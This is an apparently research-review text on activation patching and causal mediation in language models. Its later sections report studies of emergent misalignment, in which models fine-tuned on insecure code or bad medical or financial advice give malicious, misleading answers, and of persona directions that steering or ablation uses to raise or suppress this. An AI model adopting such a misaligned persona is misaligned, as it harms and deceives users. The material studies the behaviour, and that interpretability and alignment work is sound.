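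The neuron activations in an MLP block can change in many ways without affecting the block's output. In GPT-2 small, each MLP block has 3,072 neurons and a matrix that converts their activations into a 768-dimensional output. Changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity, three quarters of the total, therefore cancel out and have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues looked for a dormant path in GPT-2 small as it performs the name task. The signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers mainly indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but the original study of the circuit found no significant contribution from it.

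The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer in the intended way. The two prompts in each pair differed only in the order of the names. The researchers measured the percentage of the logit difference between the right and wrong names that each patch removed. A value of 100% means no preference on average, and a higher value means a preference for the wrong name. For comparison, they also trained a direction in the residual stream just after layer 8.

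| What they patched | MLP block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, one direction appears to carry nearly half of the effect, although replacing the whole activation, which includes that direction, makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. (No direction there is disconnected from every later component, so the researchers used the part that the name movers' queries ignore.)

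Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the directions also worked on names and sentence templates that the training had not included. When the block's weights were replaced with random matrices, a direction could still be found, and its effect was stronger than before. Random weights cannot have learned anything about the order of names, so success on this test is weak evidence of what the trained block does.

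Makelov and colleagues found the same result with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. They trained directions in MLP blocks that changed the model's answer, for example from "Paris" to "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". The effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole block. They also showed that changing a fact with a small edit to a block's weights is nearly equivalent to patching along such a direction. This would explain an earlier finding that weight edits can change a fact even in layers that do not seem to store it.

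### Whether the result is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that such directions will be common in MLP blocks, but think they reflect how networks represent information across many neurons.

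They also argue that the test for an illusion can reject a direction that everyone agrees is genuine. Makelov and colleagues had illustrated the illusion with a network whose hidden activation is (x, 0, x) and whose output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, so the output equals x. The third coordinate carries the signal, while (1, 1, 0)/√2 is the illusory direction. Patching along either direction from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5.

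Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the third coordinate's direction, which left (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gave an output of only 1.8, a fifth of the full change, so the genuine direction failed the test. But patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. If we rescale it to length 1, the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes.

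That does not fix the test here, because the illusory direction then passes too. The output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, (0, 2, 1), and once we remove the disconnected part, both candidates point along it. Without rescaling, the illusory direction does better than the genuine one, keeping 40% of its effect. So neither version of the test can identify the genuine direction in this small network. The MLP block in GPT-2 small has a 768-dimensional output, so candidates there can still differ after the removal.

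Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. They prefer to count how often a patch changes the model's answer to the intended one. By that measure, the residual-stream direction succeeded 74.8% of the time and the MLP direction only 4.2%, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They note that the logit measure can show a large effect even when the answer stays the same. If a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and the wrong name 49.5%, lowering the first to 50.25% removes about half of the logit difference without changing the answer.

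Makelov and colleagues anticipated this. Several components usually share a signal, so one that consistently removes half of the preference is important even if it cannot change the answer alone. For the purposes of mediation analysis, this is the better argument, because the method measures how much of an effect runs through a component and does not require the component to be sufficient. Wu and colleagues have a stronger case on the factual experiment, where each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. A search with so much freedom could probably find a direction that produces any answer.

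The two groups also differ over how to describe the same result. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one could say the MLP block contains two genuine signals that cancel out, as in the example of the factory workers. They find this implausible because, by their argument, such a pair would exist in nearly every MLP block between two communicating components. On either description, the order of the names has no sizeable effect through that block when the network runs normally, and the 46.7% is the effect of separating two things that always occur together.

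Atticus Geiger co-wrote the reply and also became an author of the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). Its abstract attributes the problem to "naïve approaches" to patching along directions.

### Activations that no prompt produces

The patched activation (0.5, 0.5) cannot occur naturally, because the second coordinate is 0 in every real run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, checked whether interventions typically produce unnatural activations. They tested three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of DAS. In all three, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

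Some of these departures are harmless. Adding a vector that the next matrix maps to zero cannot affect the output. A later layer might also respond only to a feature's sign, so an unusual value with the right sign would have the usual effect.

Other interventions change how the network reaches its answer. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden units, which assigns an input to class A if any of them is active. Natural members of A activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. The researchers add the average difference between A and B to each of two kinds of class B input. The network then assigns both kinds to A. One kind activates the first unit, as a natural member of A might, but the other activates only the third. The output alone does not distinguish the two cases.

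The example also shows that an average activation can be unnatural. The average of the two class A activations turns on none of the three units, so the network would not assign it to A.

Patching uses a value that occurred in a real run, which seems safer than adding an average, but it can still produce an unnatural combination of values. In the (s, 0) example, we can describe each activation by its readings along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which are equal in every real run. Both are 0.71 in the source run and 0 in the target run. The patched activation has readings of 0.71 and 0, so it doesn't match any real run.

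Grant and colleagues prove that if researchers patch individual coordinates between enough pairs of natural activations, some results will almost always fall outside the natural set. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge, but patching the second coordinate of (0, r) into (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The only exception is a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes, because any value of one coordinate can then occur with any value of the others.

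Replacing a component's whole output avoids unnatural combinations within that output, but still mixes it with activations from a different prompt. Running a fine-tuned model's activations in the base model creates the same kind of mixture, with different weights as well. This mixing is part of the definition of an indirect effect, since Y(0, M(1)) combines two conditions, and it is also the source of the cross-world objection in studies of people. Patching a feature adds a second mixture, inside the component, which the definition does not require and which depends on the direction the researcher chooses.

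### Detecting a wrong mechanism

Researchers normally can't tell whether an edit worked through the usual route, because they don't know what that route is. To get around this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway activated only above a threshold that none of the test prompts reached, so it didn't change the model's answers to them, but an edit could still trigger it. The researchers ran about 1.4 million edits and checked each one with the pathways switched off. If an edit produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, it had worked through the wrong mechanism.

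One task was to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, and the other was to choose "he" or "she" after words such as "king". Most pathways either added new neurons or pushed existing ones beyond their natural range. In the hardest version, a pathway acted through 128 existing neurons and kept each within its natural range, so only the combination was unnatural.

Liu and Chen then compared ways of picking out the wrong-mechanism successes. An obvious test measures the distance from the edited activation to the nearest natural one. In their own test, they rerun the edited model with every later MLP neuron clamped to the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer, and measure how much of the preference for that answer disappears. A variant first moves each layer's activity towards similar natural activity, which may also correct unnatural combinations. The table gives the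 range of AUROCs over models and tasks, where 0.5 is chance.

| Test | Pathway visible in single neurons | Every neuron within its natural range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Correcting combinations, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations was often worse than guessing at identifying wrong-mechanism successes, because these were closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the answer, while the genuine mechanism often needs a larger one. So a researcher cannot make an edit trustworthy just by keeping it close to natural activations. Clamping worked well on pathways that single neurons reveal, partly because it is designed to remove exactly that kind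 of activity. No test was reliable when only the combination of neuron activations was unnatural.

Searching for a direction makes the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of its successful edits depended mainly on that pathway. For subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from below 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS selects the direction that changes the answer most effectively, and the planted pathway was often easier to use than the model's own. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly 100% to below 5%, while the edits still succeeded 87% to 89% of the time.

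These pathways were artificial, so they do not show how often ordinary models contain something similar. In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful edits by standard methods depended on neurons outside their natural range, and none of the patches that replaced the whole activation did. The exception was a form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B that they barred from using the direction DAS had found before and the main direction of natural variation. On subject–verb agreement, 49 of its 154 successful edits depended on neurons outside their natural range.

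The low rates in ordinary models are reassuring only about failures that push single neurons out of range. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons went out of range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range. The results for ordinary models therefore provide almost no evidence about unnatural combinations of in-range values.

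### What a successful edit supports

If editing an activation changes the model's behaviour, that supports a claim about how the altered network responds to that edit. The claim holds even if the edit opens a dormant path, and it may be all that a developer who wants to control the model needs. But the edit does not establish that the unaltered network produces the behaviour in the same way. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same distinction, and Grant and colleagues add that whether an unnatural activation is harmful depends on which of these claims the researcher is making.

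An indirect effect through a feature can be a claim about what editing the feature would do, such as "Setting this feature to its treated value would produce 40% of the change." It can also be a claim about what happened without any edit, such as "40% of the change ran through this feature." The second claim needs evidence that the feature was part of the original process.

Makelov and colleagues collected such evidence for their residual-stream direction in the name task. The direction clearly separates prompts by the order of the names, and the S-inhibition heads write to it. It is also close to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Patching it has a similar effect to patching the whole residual stream at that point. So the direction varies naturally,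 earlier components write to it and later components respond to it, which was not the case for the direction in the MLP block.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers should state such requirements openly. In May 2026 they called on researchers who make causal claims about a network's internals to do five things:

- say in the abstract whether the claim is causal
- name the strategy that supports it
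- list the assumptions in a numbered section
- test at least one of them, or say what result would count against it
- explain how the conclusions would change if they were false

For activation patching, they list the assumptions that the chosen components include every causal pathway, that patching does not activate a dormant pathway, and that the outcome measure captures the behaviour being studied. For sparse autoencoders, they include the assumption that the latents are the model's real units rather than one of many possible ways to divide up its activations. Finding a large patching effect does not test any of these assumptions, though papers often present it as if it did.

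Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a section on such assumptions. The coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would not appear, so this is limited evidence that the papers lacked one. A smaller audit that searched the main text of ten papers also found no dedicated section, but six of the papers discussed some of their assumptions. Lin and Liu chose those ten papers themselves and say the results are not estimates for the whole field.

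The new sections are less likely to turn into boilerplate if each assumption comes with a test, and for a feature the relevant tests often take little compute. A researcher can specify exactly which vector the edit adds, remove any part of it that has no effect on later layers, and patch the whole component for comparison. That comparison takes one extra run per prompt, and for the MLP block in the name task it changed the result from 46.7% to −8%.

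## When the behaviour change comes from training

Most of the patching experiments described so far changed the prompt and kept the weights fixed. When training is the treatment, M(0) and M(1) are a component's values before and after fine-tuning, given the same prompt. The definitions of direct and indirect effects still apply, but training may also have changed the layers after the component.

Suppose a component outputs a single number, m. In the base model, m is 1 and the later layers output m. After training, m is 2 and the later layers output 3m. The four runs give these outputs:

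| | m from the base model (1) | m from the tuned model (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers of the base model | 1 | 2 |
| Later layers of the tuned model | 3 | 6 |

The total effect of training is 5. Putting the tuned activation into the base model adds 1, which is the pure indirect effect. Putting the base activation into the tuned model removes 3, which is the total indirect effect. The pure direct effect and the mediated interaction are each 2. The component's share of the change is therefore 20% if the base model receives the patch and 60% if the tuned model does.

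A product of coefficients has the same problem. Training raises m by 1, so a = 1, but b is 1 in the base model and 3 in the tuned one. When the treatment was a prompt, the interaction came from nonlinear layers. Here both models are linear, and the interaction arises because training changed b:

mediated interaction = (b after training − b before) × (m after training − m before)

A very light fine-tune changes both factors only slightly, so their product is smaller still. A heavier one gives no such assurance.

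The direct effect also has a different meaning when the treatment is training. In this example the output depends only on m in both models, so nothing bypasses the component. The direct effect of 2 comes from later layers responding differently to the same value of m. If training had left m at 1 and changed only the later layers, the output would have risen from 1 to 3 and both indirect effects would have been zero, even though the whole signal would still pass through the component. The new behaviour can therefore depend on a component whose indirect effect is zero.

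### Patching between two models

Researchers can produce the mixed runs with cross-model activation patching. They give both models the same input, save a component's activation in one model and insert it into the other. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 to study entity tracking, the ability to keep track of facts about the things a text mentions. They attributed the improvement from fine-tuning to one step of a circuit that the base model already had.

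*Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) applied the method to base models fine-tuned to specialise in one domain. Asiaee patched the specialist's activations into the base model and measured what fraction of the specialist's gain in score this reproduced. This fraction is the pure indirect effect of the patched components divided by the total effect.

Asiaee proves that recovery is exact if fine-tuning changed the computations of a certain set of components and nothing else. Patching the specialist's outputs for that whole set into the base model then reproduces the specialist on every input. The patch gives those components the specialist's values. Every other component performs the same computation in both models and now receives the specialist's inputs, so it also produces the specialist's values, all the way to the output.

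Putting the base model's outputs for that set into the specialist would likewise reproduce the base model. Under this condition, both indirect effects equal the total effect and there is no interaction. The two-model example does not meet it because training also changed the later layers.

One of Asiaee's tests on artificial models shows how easily the condition can fail. Asiaee fine-tuned only three heads of a small transformer, then patched each head's activation into the base model, just before the matrix that writes it to the residual stream. Fine-tuning had changed that matrix too, but the patched activations passed through the base model's original version. The best set of three heads recovered 71% of the gain. In a linear causal model that did meet the condition, patching the altered components recovered the full gain.

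Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so Asiaee also gives an approximation for any set of patched components:

change in score = sum of (slope × change in activation) + remainder

This is attribution patching for several components at once, and the remainder is the same kind of Taylor error as before. But each slope is measured with all the other patched components held fixed, so a component's term depends on which others are patched.

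Asiaee illustrates this with a chain in which u feeds v and v feeds the output z. Suppose each passes on what it receives, and training has raised u by 1. The results are:

- Patching u alone raises v by 1, which raises z by 1.
- Patching v alone raises z by 1.
- Patching both raises z by 1, because the patch on v overwrites whatever u sent.

The two separate effects add up to 2, although the output changed by only 1. The chain is linear, and its links are the same in both models. The error comes from adding the effects of two points on one path. Asiaee therefore uses the separate scores only to rank components, and measures the recovery of each set of components directly.

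The effects in the chain also don't show which component training altered. If training changed only u's weights, v only passes on u's change, yet both have an effect of 1. Transplanting weights instead of activations, as Sun and colleagues did, would distinguish them, because transplanting v's weights would have no effect.

### Five components out of 408

Asiaee's main experiments used Pythia-410M, a small open model with 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks. Asiaee fine-tuned all its weights on 1,024 examples from one of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) or PubMedQA (yes/no/maybe biomedical questions). The score was the average log-probability per token of the reference answer, including the end-of-sequence token that marks where the model should stop.

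The table shows how much of each specialist's gain returned when Asiaee patched the highest-ranked components into the base model. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Benchmark | Gain in log-probability | Top 3 components | Top 5 | Top 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.21 | 22% | 34% | 69% |
| MMLU | 3.82 | 74% | 93% | 98% |
| PubMedQA | 8.38 | 92% | 103% | 102% |

In a single run with the larger Pythia-1.4B on PubMedQA, five components recovered 94%. Values above 100% mean the patched base model scored slightly better than the specialist.

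Patching all 408 components recovered 100% to 101% on every benchmark. Patching them all is close to patching the whole residual stream, so this result mainly shows that changes to the embeddings and the final output steps mattered little.

The effects of the heads and the MLP blocks did not add up:

| Benchmark | All heads | All MLP blocks | Sum of the two | Both patched together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
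| GSM8K | 74% | −161% | −87% | 100% |
| MMLU | 94% | 75% | 168% | 100% |
| PubMedQA | 103% | 104% | 207% | 101% |

On GSM8K, the tuned MLP outputs made the right answer much less likely unless the tuned head outputs were also present. On PubMedQA, either group alone recovered the whole gain. The two groups could be redundant, as in the OR case, or the same effect could be counted twice, as in the chain, since heads and MLP blocks receive each other's outputs.

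Asiaee patched only from the specialist into the base model. The 93% on MMLU therefore means the tuned outputs of five components are nearly enough to produce the gain in the base model. It does not measure how much of that gain the specialist would lose if those five components' outputs were returned to their base values. On PubMedQA, the loss could be much smaller than 103%, because other components may be able to produce the same gain.

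There is also a question of what the gain consists of. None of the specialists answered the questions reliably, and on MMLU and PubMedQA they did about as well as guessing or a trivial rule:

| Benchmark | Base accuracy | Specialist accuracy | Comparison | Share of the gain from the end-of-sequence token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.0% | 3.5% | | 6% |
| MMLU | 22.7% | 23.9% | 25% by guessing | 89% |
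| PubMedQA | 40.4% | 54.1% | 54.0% by always giving the commonest answer | 62% |

On MMLU, most of the gain came from learning to stop after the answer letter. The PubMedQA specialist answered "yes" to 99.7% of the test questions. On the answer token, both specialists had a loss at least as high as that of a rule that ignores the question and predicts each answer at its overall frequency. Asiaee concludes that the gains on these two benchmarks reflect formatting, stopping and the mix of answers in the training data. The five components therefore carried a change in the form of the answers, with little sign of new knowledge. GSM8K is the only benchmark where most of the gain came from the answer text, and five components recovered only a third of the gain on it.

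The choice of score affects the ranking as well. When Asiaee ranked the components on MMLU by their effect on accuracy, the order was unrelated to the ranking by log-probability.

Finally, Asiaee tested whether knowing these locations helps with training. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's weights and trains a small added update. Asiaee restricted the update to layers chosen by their patching scores, and compared this with updating random layers and all layers, using the same number of trainable parameters each time. On GSM8K, the chosen layers did worst, with a test loss of 1.310, compared with 1.278 for random layers and 1.227 for all layers. On the other benchmarks, they did slightly better than random layers, but the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs.

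This was not the most favourable test, because Asiaee chose the layers based on their attention heads even though MLP blocks were among the highest-ranked components. But localisation and training results can also differ more generally, because a patch inserts activations that are already computed, whereas an adapter has to compute them from its inputs.

### Persona directions in finished models

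Much of the work on harmful behaviour changes treats a feature as the mediator. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. It suits mediation analysis because narrow training causes a broad behaviour change, and something inside the model presumably connects the two.

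*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* looked for the connection by comparing sparse-autoencoder latents before and after fine-tuning. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), describes the main finding as a "misaligned persona" feature that controls the behaviour. A persona here is a type of character the model can act like, such as a careless or misleading one.

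This kind of comparison measures the effect of training on the feature, which is the first leg of the triangle. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) made a similar comparison in four models. Only 7% to 27% of the latents changed, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total change. In every model, misaligning fine-tuning strengthened latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play. A latent can change during training without affecting the answers, so the researchers then chose about 30 latents per model to test by steering.

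Comparing a feature across two models also assumes that the same direction represents the same thing in both. Aneja, Mittal and colleagues provide some support for this in *Intrinsic Guardrails*. They mapped directions for personality traits and found that the relations between these directions were very similar in aligned models and their misaligned fine-tunes.

Two studies tested persona directions in finished models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, subtracted a fine-tuned model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned answers. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used a model that had not yet been fine-tuned. Nadaf showed it the same answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless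 and the other as cautious, and took up to four directions per layer from the differences in activations.

In both studies, another language model judged which answers were misaligned but still coherent. The studies used different question sets, so their rates of such answers are not comparable.

| Study | Model | Intervention | Misaligned before | Misaligned after | With a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
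| Drake and Eberstadt | 32B, trained on bad medical advice | Remove its own persona direction | 21.4% | 9.8% | about 22% |
| Nadaf | 14B, already misaligned | Remove the persona directions | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | 32B base model | Add a persona direction from a fine-tuned model | 0.6% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Nadaf | 14B, before any misaligning fine-tune | Add the main persona direction | 0% | 45.4% | 0% |

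The random controls make it unlikely that just any disturbance of this kind would have had the same effect. Removing a direction resembles noising and adding one resembles denoising, but the results are not total and pure indirect effects. An indirect effect is the change in behaviour when the mediator moves from its value in one model to its value in the other, and these experiments moved it to other values.

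Removing a direction sets its reading to zero, which need not be the reading before training. In the two-model example, setting m to 0 in the tuned model lowers the output by 6, more than the entire change that training caused. When a direction is added instead, the researcher chooses the dose, which need not reproduce the reading after training. Setting m to 4 in the base model raises the output by 3, but the pure indirect effect is 1. Nadaf's 45.4% came from the largest dose in a range fixed beforehand to keep the answers coherent. It exceeds the 27.7% that Nadaf's fine-tuning produced, so it can't be the part of that change that was mediated by the direction.

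*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives a clear example of overshooting. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its misaligned rate from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then steered the fine-tuned model with an honesty direction taken from the original model. Two versions of the method cut misalignment to 24.2% and 20.8%, but they raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, far above its level before fine-tuning. The direction can therefore counteract the misalignment, but the result doesn't show that a loss of honesty caused half of it, and the comparison doesn't include a random direction.

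Both studies of Qwen models added and removed directions, but neither added the same set it removed. Drake and Eberstadt added a direction derived from insecure code to the base model, and removed a different direction from a model trained on medical advice. Nadaf added only the main direction but removed all of them. Subtracting one result from the other within either study would therefore not give the mediated interaction.

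Drake and Eberstadt came closest with another vector, which they built in the standard chat model by contrasting "evil" and "ethical" instructions. Adding it to that model raised misalignment from 0% to 11.5%, while adding a random direction had no effect. Removing it from the layers where they expected the most effect did not reduce misalignment in the model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 27.3% of the time, compared with 21.0% without the edit. Removing it from every layer made the model incoherent. So adding a direction can produce misalignment even if a misaligned model does not depend on that direction.

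The reverse also seems possible. At the same strength, the direction derived from insecure code produced no misaligned answers in 800 attempts in the chat model, although it had an effect in the base model. Whether a direction counts as sufficient depends on the model it is applied to, as it depended on the corrupted prompt in the name task.

A proper pair of patches would use the readings that training produced. This is easy when the score is the probability of a fixed answer, as in Asiaee's study, because both models process the same tokens. In free-form answers, the two models soon write different text, so their activations no longer correspond. One remedy would be to run both models on the text the patched model has written so far, copy the reading from one to the other, and generate the next token. This would take two forward passes per token.

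The evidence also comes from few models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. A study that treats training on insecure code as the cause should also specify the training method, because the method can change the result. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32B chat model on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned after LoRA, but only 0.3% were after full fine-tuning, which updates every weight.

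### Intervening during training

The experiments above changed activations in models whose weights were fixed. Researchers can also intervene on a direction throughout fine-tuning, then test the resulting model without the intervention. Intervening during training affects the model's final weights.

This measures a different effect. Let W₁ be the weights from ordinary fine-tuning and W₂ the weights from fine-tuning with the intervention. The experiment compares

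Y(W₂, M(W₂)) with Y(W₁, M(W₁))

In each term, the mediator has the value that the model's own weights produce. The difference between the terms is therefore the total effect of changing the training procedure, not an indirect effect, which would require a term that mixes the two conditions. This total effect shows whether the behaviour would still have formed under the changed training, while an intervention on the finished model tests whether the existing behaviour depends on the direction.

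The table gives the main results from the two studies. In all four experiments, the researchers removed the intervention before testing.

| Study | Fine-tuning | Intervention during training | Ordinary training | With the intervention | With a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake and Eberstadt | LoRA on insecure code, 32B | Remove the direction | 4.75% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Nadaf | LoRA on bad financial advice, 14B | Remove the directions | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
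| Drake and Eberstadt | Full, on bad medical advice, 7B | Steer away from the direction | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Full, on bad medical advice, 32B | Steer away from the direction | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

The first row is from one training run, and two more runs gave similar results. The 7B and 32B steering results are averages of three runs. In the first 7B run, steering away raised misalignment from 24.0% to 51.2%.

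Intervening on a direction during training can have the opposite effect to intervening on it afterwards. In the 32B model trained on medical advice, removing the persona direction after training roughly halved misalignment, while steering away from it during training raised misalignment by about half. In Nadaf's study, both interventions reduced misalignment, but removing the directions during training prevented all measured misalignment, while removing them from a finished model eliminated only 36% of it. Nadaf suggests that a trained model may also express misalignment by other routes, or that the removal may work less well on a finished model.

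Drake and Eberstadt explain the increase as compensation. Suppose that fitting the training data requires the later layers to receive a reading of 2 along the persona direction. If the researcher subtracts 3 on every forward pass, training must adjust the weights to produce 5. Once the researcher stops subtracting, the later layers receive 5, and the model is more misaligned than it would have been without any steering. Removing the direction does not cause this compensation, because the later layers receive 0 whatever the weights produce along it, so changing that output cannot reduce the training loss.

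Drake and Eberstadt put more weight on the training data. They suggest that the persona is a shortcut for learning insecure code, so blocking it makes the model learn the task in another way. When the data is openly harmful, as bad medical advice is, they think the persona is part of the solution itself. This is an interpretation, and Nadaf's result counts against the data being the whole explanation. Removing the persona directions prevented misalignment even with bad financial advice, which is also openly harmful. Nadaf points out that removing a direction and steering away from it are different operations. The experiments also differ in fine-tuning method and model size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause.

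Drake and Eberstadt regard the increase of 9 to 26 percentage points as evidence that the persona mediates the misalignment. The random controls do show that training responds to this direction in particular. But the size of the increase measures how strongly training compensated, not what share of the original misalignment the direction mediated.

Steering towards the persona during full fine-tuning of the 32B model on insecure code, however, left misalignment at 0.50%, the same as without steering. So a direction that can produce misaligned answers when added to a finished model may not produce a misaligned model when added during training.

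Nadaf reports the largest reduction from any of these training-time interventions, to 0.0%, but its control is weaker than it looks. The random directions matched the persona directions in number and layer, but not in how much of the model's activity they carried. Four random directions out of 5,120 carry very little of that activity, and removing them may be harmless for that reason alone. A better control would remove other directions that carry as much activity as the persona directions.

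The intervention may also have stopped the model from learning its task. After ordinary fine-tuning, 90% of answers to financial questions showed the bad advice the model had been trained to give. After fine-tuning without the persona directions, none did. If the model never learned to give bad financial advice, it had nothing to generalise to other topics. Nadaf adds that both measures use the same alignment score, so they were likely to fall together. In Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA experiment, the model still learned to write insecure code, which made up 8.0% of its coherent code, compared with 10.4% for the random control. Their reduction from 4.75% to 1.6% is smaller but better evidence that the persona direction helps the model generalise from narrow training.
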